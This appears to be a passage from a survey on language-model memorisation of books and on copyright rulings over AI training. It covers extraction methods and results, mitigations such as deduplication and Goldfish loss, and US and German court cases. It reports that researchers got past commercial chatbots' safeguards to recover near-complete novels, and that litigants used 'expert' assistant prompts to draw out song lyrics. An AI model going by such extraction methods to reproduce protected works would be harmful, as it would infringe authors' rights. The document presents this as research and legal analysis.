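The experiments on weapons text fit Bengio and colleagues' judgement that filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrow behaviours. This is awkward for developers, who want to remove a narrow part of biology and keep the rest. In the small models of *Deep Ignorance*, a wide filter did this with little measured harm. Anthropic's narrow filters achieved little, and the company expected that filters wide enough to work would damage the scientific knowledge its users need.

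Bengio and colleagues have more confidence in checks on a model's inputs and outputs, and Wei also came to prefer them while working at a company that keeps its model weights private. Reflection can't rely on such checks once others run Beam on their own computers, but its report doesn't describe a filter for text about biological or chemical weapons.

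## Books recovered from model weights

The concern with novels is their wording, whereas with weapons text developers worry about facts that a model could restate in any words. Researchers can measure how much of a novel's wording a model has stored.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tried to extract memorised text from 200 books using 14 models. Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers got it to write out the whole book from the first few words.

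### The probability of a passage

The test starts with a 100-token passage from a book. The researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and compute the probability that it would continue with the other 50 exactly as the book does. This is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, each given all the text before it:

p(continuation) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50)

The probability of a 50-token continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is high only if the model gives nearly every token a probability close to 1.

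| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Tries needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | about 50% | 2 |
| 90% | about 0.5% | about 200 |
| 87.1% | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 50% | about 10⁻¹³% | about a quadrillion |

The researchers run the book's text through the model once and read off the probability of each token, so they don't have to wait for the model to generate the passage.

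Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it is at least 0.1%. To check that predictable prose doesn't reach this threshold, they ran the test on novels published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. They tested about 62,000 passages from one of these novels. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely passage had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion. A passage at the 0.1% threshold is 13 orders of magnitude more likely than that, so luck is not a sensible explanation for it.

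The continuation also has to be long enough to distinguish memorisation from predictable wording. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could come from predictable wording. With 50-token continuations, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the later ones, which turned out to have a copy in the training data.

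### Fourteen models and 200 books

The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that began circulating in 2020. Developers used it to train the Llama models and Pythia, an older open model. The developers of three other models in the study, DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, haven't disclosed whether they used it. Microsoft's Phi 4 served as a comparison because its training data didn't include whole copyrighted books.

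Cooper and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 books at random. They chose the other 100 themselves, including famous titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. Averages over all 200 therefore don't describe Books3 as a whole.

They moved the 100-token window along each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's characters that falls inside at least one continuation whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

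| Coverage at a probability of at least | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Harry Potter, Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Harry Potter, Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 1 65B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Pythia 12B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the study's usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covered 96.3% of Harry Potter and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. It covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from Alibaba and DeepSeek covered 5.8% and 3.9%. As with most of the 200 books, no model produced much of *The Third Man* or the play *M. Butterfly* beyond the copyright notice.

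Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B memorised the most. Among Llama models of similar size, each generation typically memorised more of a given book than the one before, although Meta trained all of them on Books3. Smaller models usually memorised less.

A low coverage score doesn't prove that the text is absent from the weights. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to almost 80% when the researchers supplied 800 tokens before each continuation instead of 50. Longer prompts made little difference for other books.

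High coverage doesn't show that a reader could get the book out of the model, because the test supplies real text from the book at every step. So Cooper and colleagues ran a separate test on Harry Potter, in which they gave Llama 3.1 70B a few words of the novel and no more of its text. The model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capitals. The researchers present this as an extreme case.

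A model doesn't always memorise a passage from the book being tested. The seven largest models all reproduced the same parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear all over the web. Phi 4 reproduced four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Leaving whole books out of Phi 4's corpus seems to have kept it from memorising them, except for passages that also appear elsewhere.

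### Stored text that is out of reach

The 0.1% threshold is deliberately cautious. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* sets a lower one for each book by running the test on a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. The threshold is the highest probability of any passage in the newer book, excluding quotations from older works. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

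By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Coates's book and almost none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold depends on a single comparison book, so a passage just above it is weak evidence of memorisation. But when the researchers raised the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* 100,000-fold, coverage was still 55.6%.

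Most of this text would never appear in practice. If a passage has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing a passage on each try, a 95% chance of extracting it takes about 3 × 10²¹ tries. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a budget of 100,000 tries for each passage, the researchers estimate that exact extraction would recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The model has therefore memorised about an eighth of the novel if memorisation means what a user could obtain, or two thirds if it means what the weights contain. Which measure matters more could depend on whether a court treats the model itself as a copy.

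Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allowed up to five token edits in each 50-token continuation. This raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from the largest OLMo 2 model from 1.42% to 2.57%. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, they found 4,324 extractable passages, 1,606 of which the exact test would have missed. A typical difference was a space after a dash. With Llama 2 7B, the exact test would have missed only 76 passages, so exact matching undercounts most in large models.

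### Four commercial models

All these results come from base models, which lack the safeguards that companies add to chatbots. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and found that their safeguards did not always prevent extraction. The study counted only near-exact runs of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

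| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Longest near-exact run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright in the United States, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But the researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and most of the experiments recovered 10% of the text or less. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced still came to about 3,700 words.

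Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly report the best single run, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, which shows that a safeguard worked but not whether the later chapters are in its weights. As a check, the researchers also tried to recover a novel published at the end of July 2025, but failed with all four models.

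The researchers told the companies about the extraction in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The extraction still worked on some of the systems when that period ended. All four models now have successors, which the study didn't cover.

### Repetition, size and fame

Harry Potter is famous and also appears in many copies and quotations, so comparing existing models can't separate the effect of fame from that of repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training their own models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They inserted passages from popular and obscure books, among other texts, into the corpus and randomly chose how many times each passage appeared, from 0 to 256.

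Both models memorised books better when the training data contained more copies of them, and the larger model needed fewer copies to do so. When popular and obscure books were repeated equally often, the smaller model memorised both about equally well, and the larger one did only slightly better on the popular books. Popular books therefore seem to be memorised better mainly because they are repeated more often.

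Observations of existing models also suggest that repetition contributes to memorisation. According to *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), 94% of the sequences memorised by a 6.9-billion-parameter model occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. Model size had a large effect in the *Gatsby* experiment, where the number of extractable passages rose from 240 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 4,324 in the largest, which has ten times as many parameters.

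Wei and colleagues found that memorisation also depends on the size of the corpus and on when a passage appears in training. A passage repeated a fixed number of times was memorised less in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The finished model hadn't memorised passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Developers often save richer text for the end of pretraining, and if that text includes books, the model will probably memorise more of them.

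Newer Llama models memorise more than older ones, even though Meta trained them on much more text, which by itself should dilute each book and reduce memorisation. Meta may have repeated books more often, but the researchers can't confirm this from outside the company. Developers may find repetition hard to avoid. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes the supply of high-quality public text as exhausted, which forces developers to train on the same text several times.

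### Deduplication, skipped tokens and output filters

The usual remedy is to remove repeated text before training, which is called deduplication. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises several studies in which careful deduplication often made models better overall.

Deduplication works less well on near-copies, such as two editions of a novel with different spelling, and corpora still contain many of them after cleaning. *Merlin* cites research in which near-copies contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies.

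Developers can also change the training itself. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduces Goldfish loss, which leaves a fixed share of tokens out of the loss. Rathi and Radford did much the same with medical words, but Goldfish loss chooses tokens based on the preceding tokens, not the subject. The training program therefore skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage, and the model never learns to predict them.

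To recite the passage, the model then has to guess the token at each gap. If the program skips one token in 50, a 500-token passage has about ten gaps. A model that guessed each one correctly half the time would get all ten right about once in 1,000 tries.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same book passages 128 times. On an overlap scale where 1 means identical text, the ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the model trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. Goldfish loss skipped only 2% of tokens, and the model did as well as the ordinary one on standard tests. The developers of Apertus, an open model family, used the method in full-scale training. *Apertus* (2025) reports an overlap of about 0.18 for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model, even for passages that had appeared 128 times, which is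 no higher than for unrelated books. The score counts partial matches, so small differences such as punctuation don't explain the low overlap.

Goldfish loss can't remove what a model has already learned. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), which applied it during further training on Wikipedia articles, exact copying fell to about the level of unseen text, but it rose slightly in a model with 405 billion parameters. The researchers think this model had already memorised the skipped tokens in its original pretraining. Skipping more tokens also slows learning. A model that skipped one token in four lagged behind an ordinary one trained on the same amount of text, and caught up only when given enough extra text to make up for the skipped tokens. Goldfish loss may also skip different tokens in two editions of a book, so a model could learn the tokens skipped in one edition from the other.

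Output filters are the last safeguard, applied after the model generates text. To use one against copying, the developer needs a copy of every protected work and has to decide how close a match to block. A filter that blocked only exact 50-token runs would miss many of the *Gatsby* passages with small edits. A looser filter would catch more of them but also block more legitimate quotation. Ahmed and colleagues found that the filters and refusals on commercial products in 2025 ranged from fairly effective to nearly useless for the books they tested. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on such filters, so they have to prevent memorisation during training or leave the book out of the training data.

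### Errors on both sides of the copyright debate

Llama 3.1 70B contains almost all of *1984* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, so the result for one book is a poor guide to the result for another. These differences contradict both sides in authors' lawsuits against AI companies. The authors have described models as giant copying machines that store all the works they trained on, and the companies have answered that models contain only statistical correlations and no one's expression.

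A model can have a low average rate of memorisation and still store a few books almost whole. In a random sample of passages from Books3, only about 0.6% were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. Companies describe memorisation as a rare bug, and averages like this seem to support them, but copyright cases usually concern particular works.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* rejects another defence, which compares the model to a monkey at a typewriter that would eventually produce Shakespeare by chance. A model can in principle produce almost any text, so the useful measure is how many more tries it needs to reproduce text from a book outside its training data than from a similar book in it. For heavily memorised passages, the difference is many orders of magnitude.

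Plaintiffs can also overstate their case. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, and some people wanted to cite it in lawsuits. Cooper (2026) responds to them in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The 85–90% figure counts any run of five matching words and combines matches from a hundred outputs for each excerpt, whereas researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

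Five words can easily match by chance, and the prompts made this more likely by supplying names, events and phrases from the book. In Cooper's invented example, a prompt mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk to the marsh. A model can then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised any of the book, yet all eight words would count as memorised.

The paper didn't run its test on books that the models couldn't have seen, so nobody knows how much of the 85–90% reflects memorisation. In 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper doesn't dispute the longest matches, which run to about 460 words, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a great deal of memorised text, but argues that the coverage figure doesn't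 measure how much.

Cooper also separates memorisation and extraction from market substitution, which is whether people could use the output instead of buying the book. A nearly complete Harry Potter could in principle replace the novel, but scattered five-word fragments couldn't, because putting them in order would require a copy of it. Ahmed and colleagues paid about $120 in usage fees to recover the book nearly whole from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far more than a paperback costs, but only about $2.44 to recover three quarters of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cost is therefore a weak argument against substitution for the few books that a model has stored almost whole, though anyone who wants a pirated copy can find one more easily elsewhere.

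## Bartz v. Anthropic and the American rulings on training

American courts have so far given extraction little weight. In the first rulings on whether companies may train language models on copyrighted books, the judges looked at how the companies obtained the books, what they did with them, and whether the result would compete with the originals. The authors who sued did not show that any model had output their text to users.

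### What Anthropic bought and what it pirated

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

Anthropic first got books from pirated collections. In early 2021 one of its founders downloaded the 196,640 books in Books3. In June he downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen, a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic knew that all three collections were pirated. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

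Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project to find another source of books. He emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

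Anthropic put both the pirated files and the scans into a central "research library", which it planned to keep forever. Its engineers picked the books they thought best for training. They copied each one into a training set, removed clutter such as page numbers, converted the text to tokens and copied the tokens many times during training. Anthropic also kept pirated books that it had decided not to train on.

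### The four factors

American law allows copying without permission when the use is fair. A judge weighs four factors:

1. Purpose: it helps the copier to use the work for something new (a "transformative" use), and it hurts to use it for profit or for the same purpose as the original.
2. Nature of the work: novels get more protection than factual works, and unpublished works more than published ones.
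3. Amount: the copier should take no more than the new purpose reasonably requires.
4. Market effect: it counts against the copier if the use takes away income that the law reserves for the copyright owner.

Courts weigh the four fair use factors without a formula, and the copier has to prove that the use was fair. Anthropic asked Judge Alsup to rule on fair use before a trial, so he had to accept the authors' version of any disputed facts.

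### Three kinds of copy

In his ruling of June 23, 2025, Alsup separately assessed the copies used for training, the scans of purchased books and the pirated library. He rejected Anthropic's argument that all its copying served one purpose, training.

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
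| Amount | For | For | Against |
| Market effect | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

Judge Alsup called the use of books to train a model "exceedingly transformative". He compared the model to a person who reads the classics, remembers them and then writes something different. He reasoned that authors can charge for a copy of a book, but not for each time a reader recalls it or draws on it. He accepted that Anthropic had chosen the plaintiffs' books because they were well written, but still found that it used them for a new purpose.

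Anthropic had copied whole books, which normally counts against fair use. The plaintiffs also argued that it could have trained its models on other books, or on none. Alsup thought this was one of their stronger arguments, but he held that the copying had to be reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary, and training takes billions of words. If a company needs hundreds of thousands of books, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using another.

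The plaintiffs predicted an explosion of AI-written books competing with theirs. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. The plaintiffs also said they were losing fees from a new market in licences for AI training. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop, but held that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to it.

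Anthropic bought print books, scanned them and destroyed each one after scanning, so the number of copies stayed the same. It didn't share the scans outside the company. Judge Alsup held that replacing a print book with a file that takes less space and is easier to search was fair use in itself, whether or not Anthropic later trained on the file.

Anthropic lost on every fair use factor for its library of pirated books. Alsup found that it had built a permanent, general-purpose collection out of books it could have bought, and that each pirated copy replaced a sale. Later training on some of the books didn't excuse this. He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy for training immediately and then deleted it. He didn't need to decide that question, because Anthropic had kept everything.

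The holding on training makes no exception for copies made from pirated files. Anthropic's liability therefore came from acquiring and keeping the pirated books, not from its finished models.

### The part played by outputs

The authors never alleged that Claude had shown users an infringing copy of their books. Alsup relied on this for three of the four factors. It supported his view that the purpose was different and that the amount copied was reasonable, and it meant that Claude wasn't replacing the books with copies. Although he assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, he gave weight to the fact that other software filtered the models' output before it reached users. He compared this to Google Books, which lets users search whole books but shows them only short snippets.

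He wrote that the case would have been different if Claude's outputs had infringed, and that the authors could sue over such outputs if they found any. The order contains no test of how well Claude's filters worked. A few months later, Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They extracted the text deliberately and used a different book, so the result doesn't contradict the record in Bartz, but it suggests that another author could bring stronger evidence to court.

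### The settlement

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but the two sides settled in August 2025, before the trial began. The law sets damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work in most cases, and reserves the highest amounts for deliberate infringement. For the roughly 482,000 books in the settlement, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

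Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in an American copyright case. It covers far fewer books than the seven million files because many files were duplicates, and because it includes only books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror whose owners had registered the copyright in the United States in time.

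Anthropic also has to destroy the files it downloaded from those two libraries and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them as evidence. It doesn't have to destroy the scans of books it bought or the models it trained. According to *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the deal settles only past liability for pirated works and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

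Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on July 20, 2026, rejecting objections that the sum was too small. By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of November 23, 2026 for the first payments, which cover about 70% of the award for each book. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund. Two law firms appealed their exclusion from the attorney fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

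Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in this case. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a suit that Richard Kadrey and 12 other authors had brought against Meta over its Llama models. Like Alsup, Chhabria found training highly transformative and ruled for the company, but he disagreed sharply with Alsup about how training affects the market for books.

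Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor because one person with a language model can produce countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take to write them. If those books flood the market for romance novels, for example, human authors will sell fewer books, even if no AI-written book resembles any of theirs. Under this theory, called market dilution, Chhabria expected training without permission to be unlawful in many cases.

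Meta won anyway because the authors had hardly argued it. They relied on two other harms:

- They said that Llama could reproduce their text. The evidence showed that it would produce no more than about 50 words of any of their books, even when testers tried to make it recite them. This fits Cooper and colleagues' result for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.
- They said that Meta should have paid them for training licences. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since owners can claim lost fees only for a use that the law already lets them charge for.

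The plaintiffs offered no real evidence of dilution itself, while Meta had evidence that Llama hadn't reduced their sales. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, also note that the judge emphasized how little the plaintiffs had shown about the market. Lemley, a law professor, formerly represented both Meta and Anthropic in these suits. The ruling applies only to the 13 authors who sued, and Chhabria made clear that others could win with a better record.

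Building that record would be difficult, because an author would have to separate the effect of AI-written books from everything else that affects sales. Meta could also reply that a model trained without that author's novels would have flooded the market anyway. The authors' best answer is that courts applying the fourth factor consider what would happen if everyone were free to do what the defendant did. Although a single novel makes no difference to a model, models could not write as they do if nobody had copied any novels. In September 2026 Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory as unsettled.

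The two judges also treated pirated books differently. Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries too, but Chhabria regarded the downloading as a step towards training and so held that it was fair use too. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them. The facts may explain part of the difference, since Alsup found that Anthropic also wanted a permanent library for other uses. But Alsup's doubts about any use of pirate sites are hard to reconcile with Chhabria's approach.

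### The Copyright Office's view

The US Copyright Office published its own analysis in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of the third part of its report on copyright and AI. It gave no single answer for all training, but it described two extremes. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair use if the outputs don't reproduce the works. In its view, companies that copy vast numbers of works to generate competing material go beyond fair use as courts have understood it, especially when they pirate the works.

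The Office supported the dilution theory, while admitting that it was new. It thought that knowingly using pirated sources should count against a developer but should not decide the case by itself, a position between those Alsup and Chhabria took a month later. It also counted effective safeguards against infringing outputs in the developer's favour. For payment, it preferred to let voluntary licensing develop before the government stepped in. Courts can consider the Office's views but don't have to follow them.

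### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training found that it was not fair use, in a case about a search engine that could not generate text. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built the search engine to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It competed with Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises.

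According to the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 memos for use as training data. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then trained its program on the memos to teach it which passages answer a question well.

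The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, examined 2,830 headnotes. For 2,243 of them, the memo question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. In February 2025 he ruled that the copying was not fair use. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, he found that the factors on purpose and market favoured Thomson Reuters, while those on the nature of the work and the amount used favoured Ross.

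The Third Circuit upheld his ruling on September 29, 2026. The judges held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose in order to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own search tool.

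Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case. She wrote that Ross's program "was not a generative AI", meaning that it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. Alsup had already declined to follow Bibas's ruling because of this difference. Ross had copied material from one legal search tool to build another, while Anthropic had copied novels to build a language model.

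The two sides of the wider debate read the decision differently. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, expects its reasoning to apply beyond legal search. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the law wrong on whether copyright protects the headnotes at all. Copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be stated in only a few ways, and a one-sentence summary of a legal rule may be such a case.

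Ross's users saw only court opinions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. The court still ruled against Ross, which should concern developers of language models, because the absence of copied text in the outputs helped Anthropic a great deal. On this point, a model that writes news summaries after training on a newspaper's archive is arguably closer to Ross than to Anthropic, while a model trained on novels and used mainly to write code is much further from Ross.

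### The cases still pending

Lemley and Cooper counted more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright in late August 2026. Most challenge training itself, and a growing number concern outputs. The best known is *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York federal court. In 2025 the court refused to dismiss a claim that the models' outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' articles. In related cases against OpenAI, it also let authors proceed with claims about particular outputs.

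Those decisions allow the plaintiffs to try to prove their claims, but they don't settle whether OpenAI's training was fair use. They also show which claims about outputs are likely to proceed. In 2024 a California court had dismissed the much broader argument that everything a model writes infringes the books it trained on. A plaintiff has a better chance with specific passages that match specific works, and extraction tests can supply those passages.

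Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the Ross decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, so no appeals court had yet ruled on a generative model. The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The *Times* is suing in New York, and Anthropic and Meta were sued in California. Copyright lawyers still expected parties in the pending suits to test the Ross decision's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

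### Identical text, different liability

Anthropic's library held five pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd* and at least one scan of a print copy the company had bought. The pirated copies exposed Anthropic to damages, but the scan did not. Because the words were the same, a classifier or word list that examines the text can't tell the two apart.

Filtering a pirated book out of the training set would not have protected Anthropic from liability. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic infringed when it downloaded the file, before any filter ran, even if it never trained on the book. Keeping the rejected files made its position worse, because it showed that Anthropic wanted them for something other than training. Buying the book afterwards could affect the damages but not the liability.

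Deduplication can also hurt a developer by removing the wrong copy of a book. Anthropic's engineers were able to delete the extra copy when a book appeared twice in a training set. A program that does this automatically and keeps whichever copy it finds first may delete the scan and keep the pirated file. To avoid this, the developer has to record where each file came from and keep that record through every stage of cleaning.

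Of the ordinary filters, a blocklist of pirate sites comes closest to what Alsup cared about, because it filters by address rather than by text. OpenAI lists piracy sites among the sources it filtered out for GPT-6 Astra. But such a list misses a novel copied onto an ordinary page, and Alsup didn't rule on that situation. He noted that Anthropic might have copied parts of the authors' books along with reviews, papers and blog posts, but left those copies aside because neither side had raised them. He also distinguished Anthropic's library from an earlier case in which a search engine had copied pirated images only because they were on the pages it indexed. A developer that picks up stray copies in a general web crawl may therefore be in a better position than one that downloads a pirate library, though neither judge decided this.

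A second-hand paperback costs a few dollars, while Anthropic is paying about $3,000 for each pirated title under the settlement. Large companies can afford to buy and scan millions of books, but this is much harder for a university or a small non-profit. A group that wants to publish its corpus can't use this method at all, because Alsup's approval of the scans depended on Anthropic keeping them to itself.

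The content of a corpus would matter more if other courts adopted the dilution theory or applied Ross to language models. A developer might then have to leave out lawfully purchased works because its model competes with them, and would need to know what kind of work each document is and which market it belongs to. Memorisation would also matter if copyright holders sued over a model's outputs. Deduplication and Goldfish loss would reduce memorisation, including of books the developer had bought.

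## GEMA v. OpenAI: whether a model contains a copy

The American rulings on training dealt with the files a developer collects and the text its model produces. They left open whether the finished model is a copy of the works it has memorised. If it is, Lemley and Cooper explain, the developer infringes by creating the model, and anyone who downloads the weights to a server makes another copy, even if nobody prompts the model for the text. A court could then order the developer to stop using the model or to destroy it, which *The New York Times* has requested in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

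Developers of open-weight models would be more exposed to liability, because they distribute copies, while companies with closed weights only make them internally. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for this difference but think it follows from a strict reading of the law. American courts have rejected the claim that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything it was trained on, but have not yet decided whether it contains a copy of what it memorised. An English court and a German court ruled on the status of models a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

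### Nine German songs

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". In its judgment of November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court treated it as undisputed that the training data for GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics of all nine songs (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

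GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were, how the chorus went, and whether it could add the first verse. ChatGPT answered without searching the web. For GPT-4o, the lawyers used custom assistants whose instructions described them as experts who could give any lyrics correctly and completely. The answers contained altered versions of the songs. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court found the original elements still recognisable.

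OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular texts. It said the weights reflect patterns learned from all the training data, and that a model produces a sequence of words only when it processes a request. It also accused GEMA of provoking the answers by trying its questions several times.

### Why the Munich court found a copy

After comparing the model's answers with the original lyrics, the court concluded that the model contained the lyrics, because OpenAI had trained on them, the model reproduced them in response to simple questions, and they were too long for the match to be chance. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports this reasoning from the court's press release.

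European law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", including indirect and partial reproduction. The court held that storing a work in a model's parameters counts as reproduction if people can make the work perceptible again with technical help. It was enough that each song was in the parameters, even in pieces, so GEMA didn't have to identify a separate block of data for each one.

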